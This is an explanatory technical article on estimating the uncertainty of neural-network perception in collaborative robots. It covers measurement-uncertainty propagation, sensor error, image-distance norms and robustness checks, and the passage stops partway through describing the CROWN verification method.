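# Run-time uncertainty estimation for neural network perception in human-robot collaboration

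## How collaborative robots perceive people, and why their uncertainty matters

Run-time uncertainty estimation means estimating how wrong a robot's perception of its surroundings may be while the robot is working. It matters most in human-robot collaboration, where a robot and a person share a space with no fence between them. Many such robots find objects and people with a camera and a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The network returns an answer for every image, but the answer alone does not show whether it is correct.

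Suppose a robot arm passes parts to a worker, who assembles them at a shared bench while an overhead camera sends images to a neural network. When the worker leans forward, a sleeve covers half of a screwdriver in the tray. The network labels the screwdriver as a bracket, so the arm closes on it with the wrong grip. Later, the worker's hand passes behind a box, and the network places the wrist 20 centimetres further from the arm than it is. The arm keeps its speed because its controller calculates that the worker is still far enough away. Neither error turns on a fault light, because no component has broken down.

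In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) describe the moments of high uncertainty caused by hidden hands and objects as rare but critical, and therefore give them extra weight in training.

### Robots without fences

For most of their history, industrial robots repeated programmed movements inside closed areas and had little need for vision. Collaborative robots are designed to work in spaces shared with people. Kristoffersson Lind (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Adaptable and Reliable Robotic Vision*, a doctoral thesis from Lund University, links the growth of interest in them to advances such as force sensing, which made robots safer to stand beside. Because people move around and leave things in new places, these robots need sensors that can track the changes.

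The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the international safety standard for industrial robot applications, no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", as Packaging News reported in *What's in a name*. Under the standard, only an application can be collaborative. The distinction matters because an arm that is harmless while it hands over foam blocks may be dangerous when it holds a blade. "Collaborative robot" is still a convenient term for a robot in a collaborative application. The International Federation of Robotics, in *New World Robotics Data* (2026), counts 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, but that figure also includes robots that work behind fences, so the number of collaborative robots is harder to determine.

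The usual protection today is a zone around the robot, which stops if anything enters. Thumm and colleagues describe this as highly conservative, because the system treats every object in the zone as a human and draws a cylinder around it as wide as a person's reach. A robot that tracked the worker's hands could keep moving safely in many situations where a zone would stop it. Perception networks are attractive because they can estimate where the hands are, but this benefit depends on the estimates being accurate.

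Engineers use these networks for three main tasks. Classification assigns one label to an image, such as "screwdriver". Detection finds each object in the image and labels it, usually with a box around it. Pose estimation locates a person's joints. In Thumm and colleagues' system, one network finds the joints in images from two cameras, geometry converts each pair of image points into one point in space, and a second network predicts where the joints will go next. Unlike a wrong label, an error in a wrist's position has a size and a direction, and placing the wrist too far from the robot is far more dangerous than placing it too close by the same distance.

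Kristoffersson Lind points out that a vision system consists of at least a camera and an algorithm, and that the whole system fails if either one does. For example, a low sun can ruin the image before the network processes it.

### What a classifier's score means

A classifier does appear to report how sure it is. Its last layer produces one raw number $y_c$ for each class $c$, and a formula called softmax converts these into scores:

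$$\text{score}_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}$$

The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they look like probabilities. If the raw numbers for screwdriver, bracket and bolt are 2, 1 and 0, the scores are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Tripling the raw numbers to 6, 3 and 0 raises the score for screwdriver to 0.95, although the ranking is the same and there is no new information about the object. The scores depend on the gaps between the raw numbers, and training determines how wide those gaps are.

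A score of 0.95 is a true probability only if 95 per cent of the labels are right among all the images that receive that score. Researchers call a network calibrated when its scores match its accuracy in this way, but often they don't match. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) report in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* that deeper networks tend to put too much probability on their top class, and Kristoffersson Lind makes the same point about larger and more complex networks.

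Scores that must add up to 1 cause a further problem, because they cannot show that an input belongs to none of the known classes. Gawlikowski and colleagues give the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs that receives a picture of a bird and has to divide the whole score between cat and dog. On a workbench, the unfamiliar object might be a tool that somebody brought from home.

A network that does well in testing may still fail in the workplace. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, attribute this to developers splitting one large set of images into a part for training and a part for testing. The two parts resemble each other but may not resemble the workplace, and networks often give wrong answers with high confidence scores on unfamiliar images. The robot also cannot measure its own accuracy on the job, because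 it has no correct labels to check its answers against. Kristoffersson Lind describes a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla under automated control drove into the side of a truck that its vision system had failed to detect against a bright sky.

Most networks that output numbers, such as the wrist coordinates used in pose estimation, give no confidence score unless their designers add one.

### Perturbations, errors and uncertainties

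If a network's own confidence score is unreliable, one can test its answer by changing the image slightly and observing whether and how the answer changes. An input perturbation is a small change to what the network receives, such as camera noise, blur from the arm's movement, or light from a lamp being switched on. Some perturbations occur naturally, and engineers add others on purpose.

Judging whether a change to an image is small requires a measure of distance between images. A computer stores a grey image as a list of brightness values, one for each pixel, say from 0 for black to 1 for white. A common way to compare two images is to subtract them pixel by pixel, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, brightening every pixel by 0.01, which few people would notice, gives a distance of $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01^2} = 1$. Changing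 a patch of 10 by 10 pixels by 0.1 also gives a distance of 1, and so does turning a single pixel from black to white. The distance does not depend on where the change occurs or whether the altered patch contains a fingertip.

A measurement error is a single number, the difference between a reading and the true value, and anyone who knows it can correct the reading. A measurement uncertainty is a range or distribution of values that the true quantity may plausibly have, usually with a confidence level. *Safety Evaluation of Robot Systems via Uncertainty Quantification* (Baek and Kröger, 2023) gives the example of a robot that measures its distance to a person as 1.5 metres with an uncertainty of 0.2 metres. The person is then between 1.3 and 1.7 metres away, with a certain probability. If the true distance is 1.4 metres, the error is 0.1 metres, but the robot can't calculate this during operation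 because it doesn't have the true distance. It has only the uncertainty, so a cautious controller would plan for a distance of 1.3 metres.

Baek and Kröger note that overestimating the distance can hide a dangerous situation, while underestimating it sets off false alarms and wastes time. An alarm that monitors the network can fail in two similar ways: a missed error, where perception is wrong and no alarm sounds, and a false stop, where perception is right but the robot halts or slows. Stopping the robot permanently would eliminate missed errors, but Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, warn that robots that rely only on avoidance may halt or withdraw so often that useful collaboration becomes impossible. They also warn that a comfortable predicted safety margin can mislead when perception is uncertain, and ask developers to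 check confidence estimates against observed accuracy.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Most machine-learning researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty, or data uncertainty, comes from the data themselves, as when sensor noise blurs a fingertip into the background or two parts look identical from above. Training on more images of the same kind does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty, comes from gaps in what the network has learned. For example, a network has high epistemic uncertainty about gloved hands if its training images included none, and adding some would reduce it.

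*Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity-based Optimization Methods for Robot Systems* (Baek, 2024), a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, argues that the division between aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible) uncertainty holds only for a particular learning problem, defined by the kind of input, the possible outputs, the family of models and the distribution of data. Changing any of these moves the boundary. Suppose a grey glove lies on a grey bench. For a network that receives only colour images, the confusion between the two is aleatoric, because more colour images will not separate them. Adding a depth camera removes this uncertainty, because the glove stands out by its height.

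A robot builder then has trouble combining the camera's error with the network's uncertainty. The camera's data sheet may give a depth error of a few millimetres, while the network's epistemic uncertainty may be 0.3 on a scale specific to that network and its training data. Baek wanted a single figure for the whole system, hardware and software together, but there is no rule for adding these two numbers.

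The objection is fair for classifiers but weaker for networks that output positions. Thumm and colleagues train theirs to predict, for each joint, how widely the true position is likely to scatter around the estimate. This is an aleatoric uncertainty measured in units of length, and they correct its size using recordings kept out of training. Kristoffersson Lind merges aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty into one score. Baek's alternative also depends on context, because the thesis requires engineers to reset its parameters for each application. Its more modest advantage is that a robot can compute at run time how far an image and the output have each moved, without first deciding which part of the uncertainty is reducible.

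### Where the idea came from

That alternative is robustness, which means that a small change in the input changes the output little or not at all. Much of the research on robustness dealt with attacks, in which someone deliberately alters an image, sometimes very slightly, so that a network mislabels it. Researchers therefore tried to work out how much an image could be altered before the network's answer changed.

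Measurement science had been dealing with a similar question for sensors, though without considering attackers. Its standard reference, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, describes how to state an instrument's uncertainty and carry it through a calculation to the final result. The second step depends on sensitivity, which is how much the result changes when an input changes.

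Baek, Ledermann and colleagues (2023) connected measurement uncertainty with robustness in *Combining Measurement Uncertainties with the Probabilistic Robustness for Safety Evaluation*. Both describe how much an output changes when its input changes, and Baek's thesis treats robustness as a special case of sensitivity. The Karlsruhe group replaced the attacker's alterations with disturbances that a robot encounters in normal operation, such as camera noise, poor light and its own motion. However, a sensor's data sheet bounds how far a reading may be from the truth, while robustness only describes how far one output is from another, so a network can be robust even if it gives the same wrong label to every version of an image.

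The change of purpose also moved the idea from security to safety. Security concerns deliberate attacks, while safety, as Baek uses the word, concerns unintended failures, and the thesis assumes that the system has no security holes. In practice the two overlap, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for the robots themselves, adds cybersecurity requirements where they affect safety, according to ANSI's summary, *ISO 10218-1:2025*. But the distinction affects how strict a test has to be. An attacker looks for the most damaging alteration, so a defence has to hold for all of them. For accidental changes, such as those caused by a flickering lamp, a property that holds for nearly all small changes may be enough, which is why the group chose a probabilistic form of robustness.

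The Karlsruhe work began with grasping rather than human safety. In 2022 Baek, Pohl and colleagues used uncertainties to help a humanoid robot choose how to grasp objects in a cluttered box. The robot succeeded in 73.8 per cent of 187 attempts, compared with 32.6 per cent of 932 attempts when it picked grasps at random. Because the baseline was random, the gain reflects the whole scoring method and not the uncertainties alone. A paper by Baek, Ledermann and Kröger, published in 2023, then estimated the uncertainty of components that have no data sheet, including neural networks, by monitoring quantities that should stay constant. Also in 2023, Baek and Kröger presented at a robotics conference their method for carrying uncertainties through to the distance between robot and person. In August *Uncertainty-aware Risk Assessment of Robotic Systems* (2023) applied measurement uncertainty to simulated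 accidents in three collaborative scenarios. The paper that combined robustness with measurement uncertainty followed in October, and Baek defended the thesis in July 2024.

To apply the method, engineers first measure the sensors' errors and the stability of the network's output separately and combine them. Next, they set alarm thresholds from recorded data and check that the alarms coincide with real mistakes. Only then can they extend the method to people's positions, let it slow or stop the robot, and try to show that the whole system is safe enough.

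## Measuring the error of the sensors

A camera records the scene at the shared bench, sensors in the joints measure the robot arm's position, and a laser scanner may scan the floor around it. Each device has its own error, separate from any error in the network. If engineers measure these errors first, they can later tell whether the network's output changed because the image was noisy or because the network is sensitive to small changes in its input.

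The standard method comes from the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM), whose current text is *Evaluation of measurement data* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, 2008). Its rules are meant for a broad range of measurements. The method starts from a formula $a = f(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, where $a$ is the quantity of interest, such as the distance between a hand and a gripper, and $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the readings used to calculate it. Each reading has a standard uncertainty $u(x_i)$, expressed as a standard deviation, so that readings from different devices can be treated in the same way.

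### Repeated readings and data sheets

There are two ways to find a standard uncertainty. A Type A evaluation uses statistics on repeated observations. An engineer takes $n$ readings $q_1, \dots, q_n$ under the same conditions and calculates their mean, their variance and the uncertainty of the mean:

$$\bar q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} q_j, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(q_j - \bar q)^2, \qquad u(\bar q) = \frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

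Suppose a sensor measures the distance to a wall five times and returns 2.003, 1.998, 2.001, 2.006 and 1.997 metres. The mean is 2.001 metres, the standard deviation $s$ is 3.7 mm, and the uncertainty of the mean is 1.6 mm. A robot that averages five readings before it moves can use 1.6 mm, but one that acts on every new reading has to use 3.7 mm, because averaging readings in the laboratory does not make a single later reading more precise.

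Five readings are also too few. According to the Guide, a standard deviation estimated from 10 normally distributed observations is uncertain by 24 per cent, and one estimated from 50 is uncertain by 10 per cent. The formulas assume independent readings. Frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart under a slowly flickering lamp share much of their error, so a thousand of them may contain far less information than a thousand independent readings.

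A Type B evaluation uses any other knowledge, such as data sheets, calibration certificates or experience with similar devices. The engineer usually has to convert the given figure to a standard uncertainty. If a certificate gives three standard deviations, the standard uncertainty is a third of that. If a data sheet gives only limits of $\pm b$, and nothing suggests that some values between them are more likely than others, the Guide treats them all as equally likely, which gives $u = b/\sqrt 3$.

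The S3000, a laser scanner made by the German company SICK, shows why the conversion needs care. SICK's *Operating instructions S3000 Safety Laser scanner* (2025) list a systematic error of ±5 mm for distances up to 5.5 metres, measured on a very dark surface. With the random part included, the error is ±24 mm at one standard deviation, ±43 mm at two and ±62 mm at three. Halving the second figure gives 21.5 mm rather than 24 mm, because the figures seem to consist of a fixed 5 mm plus about 19 mm for each standard deviation. An engineer following the Guide would convert the fixed part to $5/\sqrt3 = 2.9$ mm and combine it with the 19 mm to get 19.2 mm. SICK's figure of 24 mm is more cautious because it adds the full 5 mm.

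Type A and Type B describe only how someone arrived at a figure, though they are often confused with random and systematic error. The scanner's random scatter is Type B for a customer who reads it in the instructions and Type A for one who measures it. Using both figures in the same calculation would count the scatter twice.

In the Karlsruhe papers, Baek and Kröger reverse the Guide's labels, using "Type A" for uncertainties that a manufacturer or a model supplies and "Type B" for those that have to be estimated from measurements. Baek's 2024 thesis follows the Guide. The difference doesn't affect the calculations, since both types enter the formulas in the same way, but anyone who combines tables from the two works should check which convention applies.

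### From separate errors to the error in a distance

The next step is to carry the input uncertainties through to the final quantity. For small uncertainties that are independent of one another, the formula is

$$u(a) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 u(x_i)^2}$$

The derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$ is the sensitivity of the result to input $i$. We square the terms before adding them because independent errors partly cancel.

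Inputs are often not independent, for example when two positions come from the same camera. The general version therefore includes the covariance $u(x_i, x_j)$, which measures how far two errors rise and fall together:

$$u(a) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,u(x_i, x_j)}$$

When $i = j$, the covariance is $u(x_i)^2$, so the first formula is a special case of the second. The second formula appears here as Baek and Kröger print it. The version in Baek's thesis sums over each pair of different inputs only once but omits the factor of 2 that this requires.

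Suppose a hand is 1.80 metres along the bench with a standard uncertainty of 40 mm, and the gripper is at 0.60 metres with 30 mm. The distance is $1.80 - 0.60 = 1.20$ metres. The sensitivities are 1 and −1, so for independent errors the uncertainty is $\sqrt{40^2 + 30^2} = 50$ mm. Assuming a normal distribution, the true distance lies within twice this uncertainty of the estimate about 95 per cent of the time, which gives an interval of 1.10 to 1.30 metres.

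If one camera supplies both positions, a slight tilt may push both in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is $0.5 \times 40 \times 30 = 600$ mm², and the uncertainty falls to $\sqrt{1600 + 900 - 2 \times 600} = 36$ mm because a shared error cancels in the subtraction. A correlation of −0.5 raises it to 61 mm. Without the factor of 2, the formula would give 56 mm instead of 61 mm, so the misprint can make a robot look safer than it is.

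Both formulas replace $f$ by a straight line near the measured values. This works for a subtraction. For a distance in two dimensions, $\sqrt{\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2}$, it can fail badly when the hand is very close to the gripper, which is when the robot most needs a good estimate of the error. If both measured offsets are zero, the function has a sharp point and no derivative.

For such cases the Joint Committee published a supplement, also titled *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), which replaces the formula with random sampling, known as the Monte Carlo method. It handles any number of inputs and one output. Baek and Kröger adopt it in five steps:

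1. Choose the number of trials, $M$.
2. Draw $M$ sets of input values at random from the probability distributions of the inputs.
3. Calculate $a = f(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ for each set.
4. Sort the $M$ results in increasing order, which gives an approximate distribution function $G$.
5. Read the uncertainty of $a$ from $G$.

With 10,000 trials, for instance, about 95 per cent of the results lie between the 250th and 9,750th sorted values. When the measured positions of the hand and gripper coincide and each offset has an independent, normally distributed error of 30 mm, sampling gives an average distance of 38 mm, with 95 per cent of the results below 73 mm, so the measured distance of zero is almost certainly too small.

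Baek and Kröger use normal distributions for the inputs, but the procedure works just as well with other distributions, including lopsided ones, provided that somebody has measured them. If the inputs are correlated, step 2 has to draw them jointly, since drawing each one separately would remove the correlation. Sampling is also poor at finding rare events. Ten thousand trials will usually contain no example of an error that occurs once in a million readings, and safety standards address errors about that rare.

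A robot needs a person's speed relative to the arm as well as the distance. The Joint Committee has a separate document for measurements with several outputs. Its newer introduction to the Guide, JCGM (2023), still refers readers to the 2008 texts for the basic formula and for Monte Carlo sampling.

### Devices without a data sheet

Some components come with no error figure. This is common for software, and even a good data sheet may not cover the lighting in a particular workshop. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration using Conservation Measures* (2022), Baek, Ledermann and Kröger proposed using the component to repeatedly measure something known not to change, and treating every deviation as the component's uncertainty.

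A bolt in the bench, for example, has a constant position $r$, so $\partial r / \partial t = 0$. Baek calls this a conservation equation. If a camera and its software place the bolt at 400 mm in one frame and 403 mm in the next, the 3 mm difference must come from the measurement. The distance between two bolts gives a second equation, and using both makes the estimate more precise.

The engineer then decides how long to record. Baek estimates the statistical uncertainty from $N$ readings as $1/\sqrt N$, so a tolerance of 1 per cent requires 10,000 readings, or about five and a half minutes at 30 frames a second. Conditions have to stay constant during each recording. The engineer then uses bootstrapping, drawing many new samples from the recorded deviations, with repeats allowed, and calculating the mean of each. The spread of these means indicates how much the result depends on the particular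 readings. The engineer can also use a statistical test to check whether the deviations grow with another variable, such as room brightness.

The robot can repeat this while it works, which is the method's main advantage over a data sheet. If a lamp fails and the bolt's measured position starts to fluctuate, the estimated uncertainty rises within seconds.

Baek tested the method on the SICK S3000, a scanner whose error was already known. The scanner recorded static objects 100 times in unchanging conditions. At a range of 4.0 metres, the method gave an uncertainty of 0.0038 metres, or 0.095 per cent, at a confidence level of 95 per cent. Baek compares this with a manufacturer's figure of 0.091 per cent and attributes the relative difference of about 4 per cent to the limited number of recordings.

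The agreement is weaker than it looks. The manufacturer's 0.091 per cent matches SICK's systematic error of 5 mm divided by the 5.5 metre range. At 4.0 metres, the same 5 mm would be 0.125 per cent, and the measured error is 3.8 mm. More importantly, the two figures seem to describe different kinds of error. A systematic error is the same in every reading, so repeated readings of a static object cannot reveal it. A scanner that measured every distance 50 mm too long would still satisfy the conservation equation.

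SICK's figure for the random part, about 19 mm, would be the more natural comparison, but it applies to a very dark surface, and readings from brighter test objects might well scatter less. The mean of 100 independent readings with a scatter of 19 mm has a standard uncertainty of 1.9 mm, or 3.8 mm at 95 per cent confidence. The match with Baek's result may be a coincidence, but the calculation shows that 3.8 mm is a plausible error for an average and a very optimistic one for a single reading.

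Measurements of static objects miss other errors too. At the scanner's coarser setting, its beams are half a degree apart, or 35 mm at a distance of 4 metres. The edge of a box can lie anywhere between two beams, but the readings look steady because the beams hit the same places on every scan. Delay doesn't affect the measured position of an object that stays still, and a neural network may return the same wrong position in every frame. To correct a constant offset, one can place a target at a distance known from a better instrument and compare the readings. The conserved-quantity method then gives the scatter around the corrected value.

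Safety practice allows for much larger errors than 3.8 mm. DGUV, the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, studied how companies set up laser scanners and found that detection zones sometimes had the wrong dimensions. It advises following the manufacturer's instructions and enlarging the zone to allow for measuring error. For the S3000, SICK generally requires an extra 100 mm, close to the 99 mm it lists for an error of five standard deviations.

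### Delay and movement

An accurate reading can still be out of date. The camera in Baek and Kröger's simulation takes 30 frames a second, or one every 33 milliseconds. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels about 17 mm between frames. Exposure, data transfer and the network's calculation add to the delay, and if the total reaches 100 milliseconds, the arm is 50 mm from where the image shows it. The S3000 has a basic response time of 60 or 120 milliseconds, depending on its settings. At 120 milliseconds, the same arm moves 60 mm before the scanner reacts, which is more than the scanner's measuring error at two standard deviations.

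Delay always places a moving object behind its true position, so it should not go into the square-root formula as noise. The Guide's rule is to correct known effects of this kind and keep only the uncertainty of the correction. The controller has the arm's speed, so it can shift the arm's measured position forward. If the delay is 33 milliseconds, give or take 5, the correction is 17 mm and the remaining uncertainty is 2.5 mm. More uncertainty remains for a person, because the robot can only estimate their speed.

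### From sensor error to a distance between images

A scanner's error is best measured in millimetres, but a neural network takes pixels as input. The tolerance radius $\delta$, the largest input change for which engineers want the network's output to remain stable, is a distance between two images. The sensor errors therefore have to be converted into such a distance before they can be compared with the network's behaviour.

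Baek defines $\delta$ with an arbitrary distance measure, so the user chooses one. Two common choices are the Euclidean norm, introduced earlier as the square root of the summed squared differences, and the maximum norm, which is the largest difference at any single pixel. The same value of $\delta$ can describe very different sensor errors in the two norms.

Small networks are often tested on grey images of 28 × 28 pixels. Cameras usually store brightness in 256 grey levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1, one level is 1/255. If every pixel changes by the same amount $c$, the Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{784}\,c = 28c$. A radius of $\delta = 0.2$ then allows a change of $0.2/28 \approx 0.007$ per pixel, or about 2 grey levels, which is barely visible. In the maximum norm, the same radius allows every pixel to change by 0.2, or 51 grey levels, which can turn a dark grey tool medium grey.

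The choice also determines which disturbances count as large. In the table below, the image covers just under half a metre of the bench, so one pixel covers 17 mm and the arm moves one pixel between frames. The arm's front and back edges are each 10 pixels long, and the 20 pixels along them change by half the brightness range.

| Disturbance | Euclidean distance | Maximum distance |
|---|---|---|
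| Camera noise with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels | 0.22 | about 0.03 |
| A lamp that brightens every pixel by 5 grey levels | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| One faulty pixel that turns from black to white | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The arm moves by one pixel | 2.24 | 0.50 |

With $\delta = 0.2$, all four disturbances, including ordinary camera noise, fall outside the radius in the Euclidean norm. In the maximum norm, the noise and the lamp fall inside it. A single faulty pixel is a larger change than the arm's movement in the maximum norm but a smaller one in the Euclidean norm.

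When disturbances occur together, their Euclidean distances also have to be combined. Random noise is unrelated to the even brightening from the lamp, so their distances add roughly like independent errors, giving $\sqrt{0.22^2 + 0.55^2} = 0.59$. The combined distance for any two disturbances is at most their sum, here 0.77.

In practice, measuring the distance is easier than calculating it. An engineer leaves the scene unchanged, averages about a hundred frames to obtain a clean reference input $x_0$, and then records several thousand more while switching lamps on and off. Each frame's distance from $x_0$ directly measures how much normal operation changes the input. A single frame is a poor reference because it contains noise, which would raise the first figure in the table from 0.22 to 0.31. The measurement should also use images already cropped and resized for the network. Shrinking an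 image by averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels cuts independent noise to a quarter, so the noise figure on the camera's data sheet would be too high.

Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so no radius $\delta$ can cover every frame. If the engineer chooses a $\delta$ that covers 99 per cent of the recorded frames, then at 30 frames a second about 18 frames a minute will exceed it, even when nothing is wrong. $\delta$ also depends on the size of the image. Noise of 2 grey levels produces a Euclidean distance of 0.22 at 28 × 28 pixels but 11.3 at 1920 × 1080, so a $\delta$ measured at one resolution cannot be reused at another. Dividing the Euclidean distance by the square root of the number of pixels removes this dependence and gives 0.008 in both cases.

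## Measuring how stable the network's output is on each frame

Once engineers know how much noise, lighting and faulty pixels can change an image, they can measure how much those changes affect the network's output. The robot has to repeat this measurement on every frame, because a network that reliably labels a well-lit screwdriver may become unreliable on the next frame, where a sleeve covers the handle. At 30 frames a second, the robot has about 33 milliseconds to process each frame.

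### Three definitions of robustness

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, compare three definitions. Local robustness concerns a single reference input $x_0$. It requires every image within the tolerance radius $\delta$ to produce the same output:

$$\|x - x_0\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x_0) \quad \text{for every } x$$

Global robustness requires this around every possible image:

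$$\|x - x'\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x') \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } x'$$

A classifier can satisfy the global condition only if it gives every image the same label. Suppose the network labels one photograph "screwdriver" and another "bracket", and we turn the first into the second by changing one pixel at a time by one grey level. At some step the label must switch. The images just before and after that step differ by one grey level in one pixel, so they lie within any useful $\delta$ of each other but have different labels. Mangal and colleagues make the weaker claim that the global form is too strong for practical use and intractable to check.

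Most images along that path are blends of two photographs that no camera at the bench would record. Mangal and colleagues therefore take into account how likely each image is. Their third definition, probabilistic robustness, is

$$\Pr_{x,x'\sim D}\big(\|f(x')-f(x)\| \le k\,\|x'-x\| \;\big|\; \|x'-x\| \le \delta\big) \ge 1-\epsilon$$

$D$ is the distribution of images that the network receives in service, $k$ is the sensitivity bound, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted share of exceptions. For two images no further apart than $\delta$, the outputs must, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, differ by at most $k$ times the distance between the images. The condition compares numbers, so for a classifier $f(x)$ has to be the scores instead of the label. For a pose network, $f(x)$ can be the wrist's position. Many verification papers write $\epsilon$ for the radius, which is always $\delta$ here.

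The 2019 paper describes an algorithm for checking this condition but reports no experiments. The condition describes the network's behavior across all pairs of similar images, so to monitor one frame, an engineer can fix $x$ at the current image and draw only $x'$ at random.

Researchers often look for the largest $\delta$ at which local robustness holds, which *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) defines as the local robustness radius. This radius differs from image to image. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues summarise a network by the radius that nearly all images reach, for example 95 per cent of them. They needed radii for about 100 images to tell reliably which of two networks was more robust, or 200 if they made no assumption about how the radii were distributed. They used only images that the network had labelled correctly.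 A robot can't make that selection during operation, and it needs a separate test to check whether a stable answer is correct.

### Testing disturbed copies

The simplest way to measure stability is to make many slightly altered copies of the current image, run the network on all of them and count how often the label changes. This requires no knowledge of the network's internal structure.

Suppose the network's label stays the same on 300 randomly altered copies of a frame. If the true chance of a label change were 1 per cent, this would happen with probability $0.99^{300} = 0.049$, so an engineer can state with 95 per cent confidence that the chance is below about 1 per cent. This holds only for the distribution that produced the copies. If they were made by adding random pixel noise, the result does not cover a change of lighting.

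If none of $n$ copies changes the label, the upper limit on the probability of a change is about $3/n$ at 95 per cent confidence. To show that fewer than one copy in a million changes the label, the robot would need 3 million copies. A confidence of 95 per cent is low for a measurement that the robot repeats 30 times a second, since the limit could be wrong in more than one frame every second. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent for a limit of 1 per cent takes about 690 copies.

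*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) aims to estimate the probability of rare label changes from fewer copies by using the network's scores as well as its labels. For each copy, it records the highest score among labels other than the original. If these scores follow a normal distribution, their mean and standard deviation give the probability that a wrong label scores above a chosen limit, even if none did in the copies tested.

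In Levy and Katz's first example, the highest wrong score averaged 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. They chose a limit of 0.6, about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so about 96 per cent of copies pass. But the scores add up to 1, so any wrong label that scores above 0.5 is the network's answer. On the fitted distribution, the network therefore mislabels nearly half the copies of an image whose robustness is rated at 96 per cent. Levy and Katz reason that a safety system would warn its operator about low scores anyway, but that is only reassuring if the scores are well calibrated.

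The normal distribution is also a problem, because it fitted the scores for only 1,282 of 10,000 test images. Levy and Katz applied a standard transformation to the other scores and tested again for normality. With changes of up to 0.04 per pixel, or about 10 grey levels, they obtained a result for 90 per cent of images. They argue that the results are sound because of the normality test, but a thousand copies contain few extreme scores, so the test can't confirm that the normal distribution fits far out in the tail, where the rare errors are.

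They tested 1,000 copies of each of 10,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels square, on a network called VGG16. This took 37 minutes on a rented graphics processor (GPU), or about 0.22 milliseconds per copy. At that speed, 300 copies would take 67 milliseconds, twice the 33 milliseconds available. About 150 copies fit into that time, but with that many the upper limit on the chance of a change rises from 1 to 2 per cent.

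Later work on the same method has tested its accuracy more than its speed. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) reports a run time of about 8 minutes regardless of model size, in which time a camera at the bench would record 14,400 frames. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports estimates within 1 per cent of exact counts in under 16 minutes, where exact counting took hours and timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger networks. An error of up to 1 per cent matters little if the network fails on one copy in ten, but it is too large to detect a failure rate of one in ten thousand.

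### The slope at the current image

Taking the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel is a measurement that takes less computation. This derivative is the same sensitivity that the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement uses to calculate how sensor errors affect the result of a formula. The software that trains neural networks already computes such derivatives by working backwards from the output to the input.

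For a classifier, the useful output is the score margin $m(x)$, which is the winning label's logit (its raw score before softmax) minus the highest logit of any other label. The label changes when the margin falls below zero. Softmax scores are less suitable because they flatten out near 1. At a score of 0.999, the score changes by only about 0.001 per unit change in its logit, so even an unstable network may appear stable.

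Let $\nabla m$ be the list of derivatives of the margin $m$ with respect to each pixel. A small change $\Delta x$ in the image then alters the margin by about $\nabla m \cdot \Delta x$. For image changes of a given Euclidean length, the largest change in the margin is about $\|\nabla m\|$ times that length. Computing $\nabla m$ usually takes about twice as long as running the network, so if one run takes 5 milliseconds, computing both the output and $\nabla m$ takes about 15 milliseconds. A wrist position needs three backward calculations because it has three coordinates.

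A limit on the slope gives a safe radius. Suppose the margin is 2 and changes by at most 5 per unit of Euclidean distance. The label then can't change within a radius of

$$\frac{m(x_0)}{k} = \frac{2}{5} = 0.4$$

On a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels, camera noise of 2 grey levels gives a distance of 0.22, which is within the safe radius. A lamp that brightens every pixel by 5 grey levels gives a distance of 0.55, which is outside it. The figure of 5 used to calculate the radius has to apply to the margin. If it applied to each raw output separately, one could fall while the other rose, and the safe radius would be only 0.2.

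The derivative at the current image gives a fast estimate for very small changes, but it does not guarantee such a limit, because the slope may be steeper nearby. Most networks are built from neurons called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The output is a straight-line function of the pixels until some neuron crosses zero, and then the slope changes abruptly. If the slope is 5 up to a distance of 0.05 and 20 beyond it, the margin can reach zero at a distance of 0.14 instead of the 0.4 that the derivative predicts.

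### Proofs for every image within the radius

A verifier is a program that tries to prove local robustness for all images within $\delta$. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists the three possible results: a proof, an image that changes the label, or no conclusion. Finding the exact radius for a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids run times that can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, avoided this cost by proving a smaller radius. Their method, CROWN, works as follows for a ReLU network:

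1. For each neuron, find a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ on the number it can receive when the image changes by at most $\delta$.
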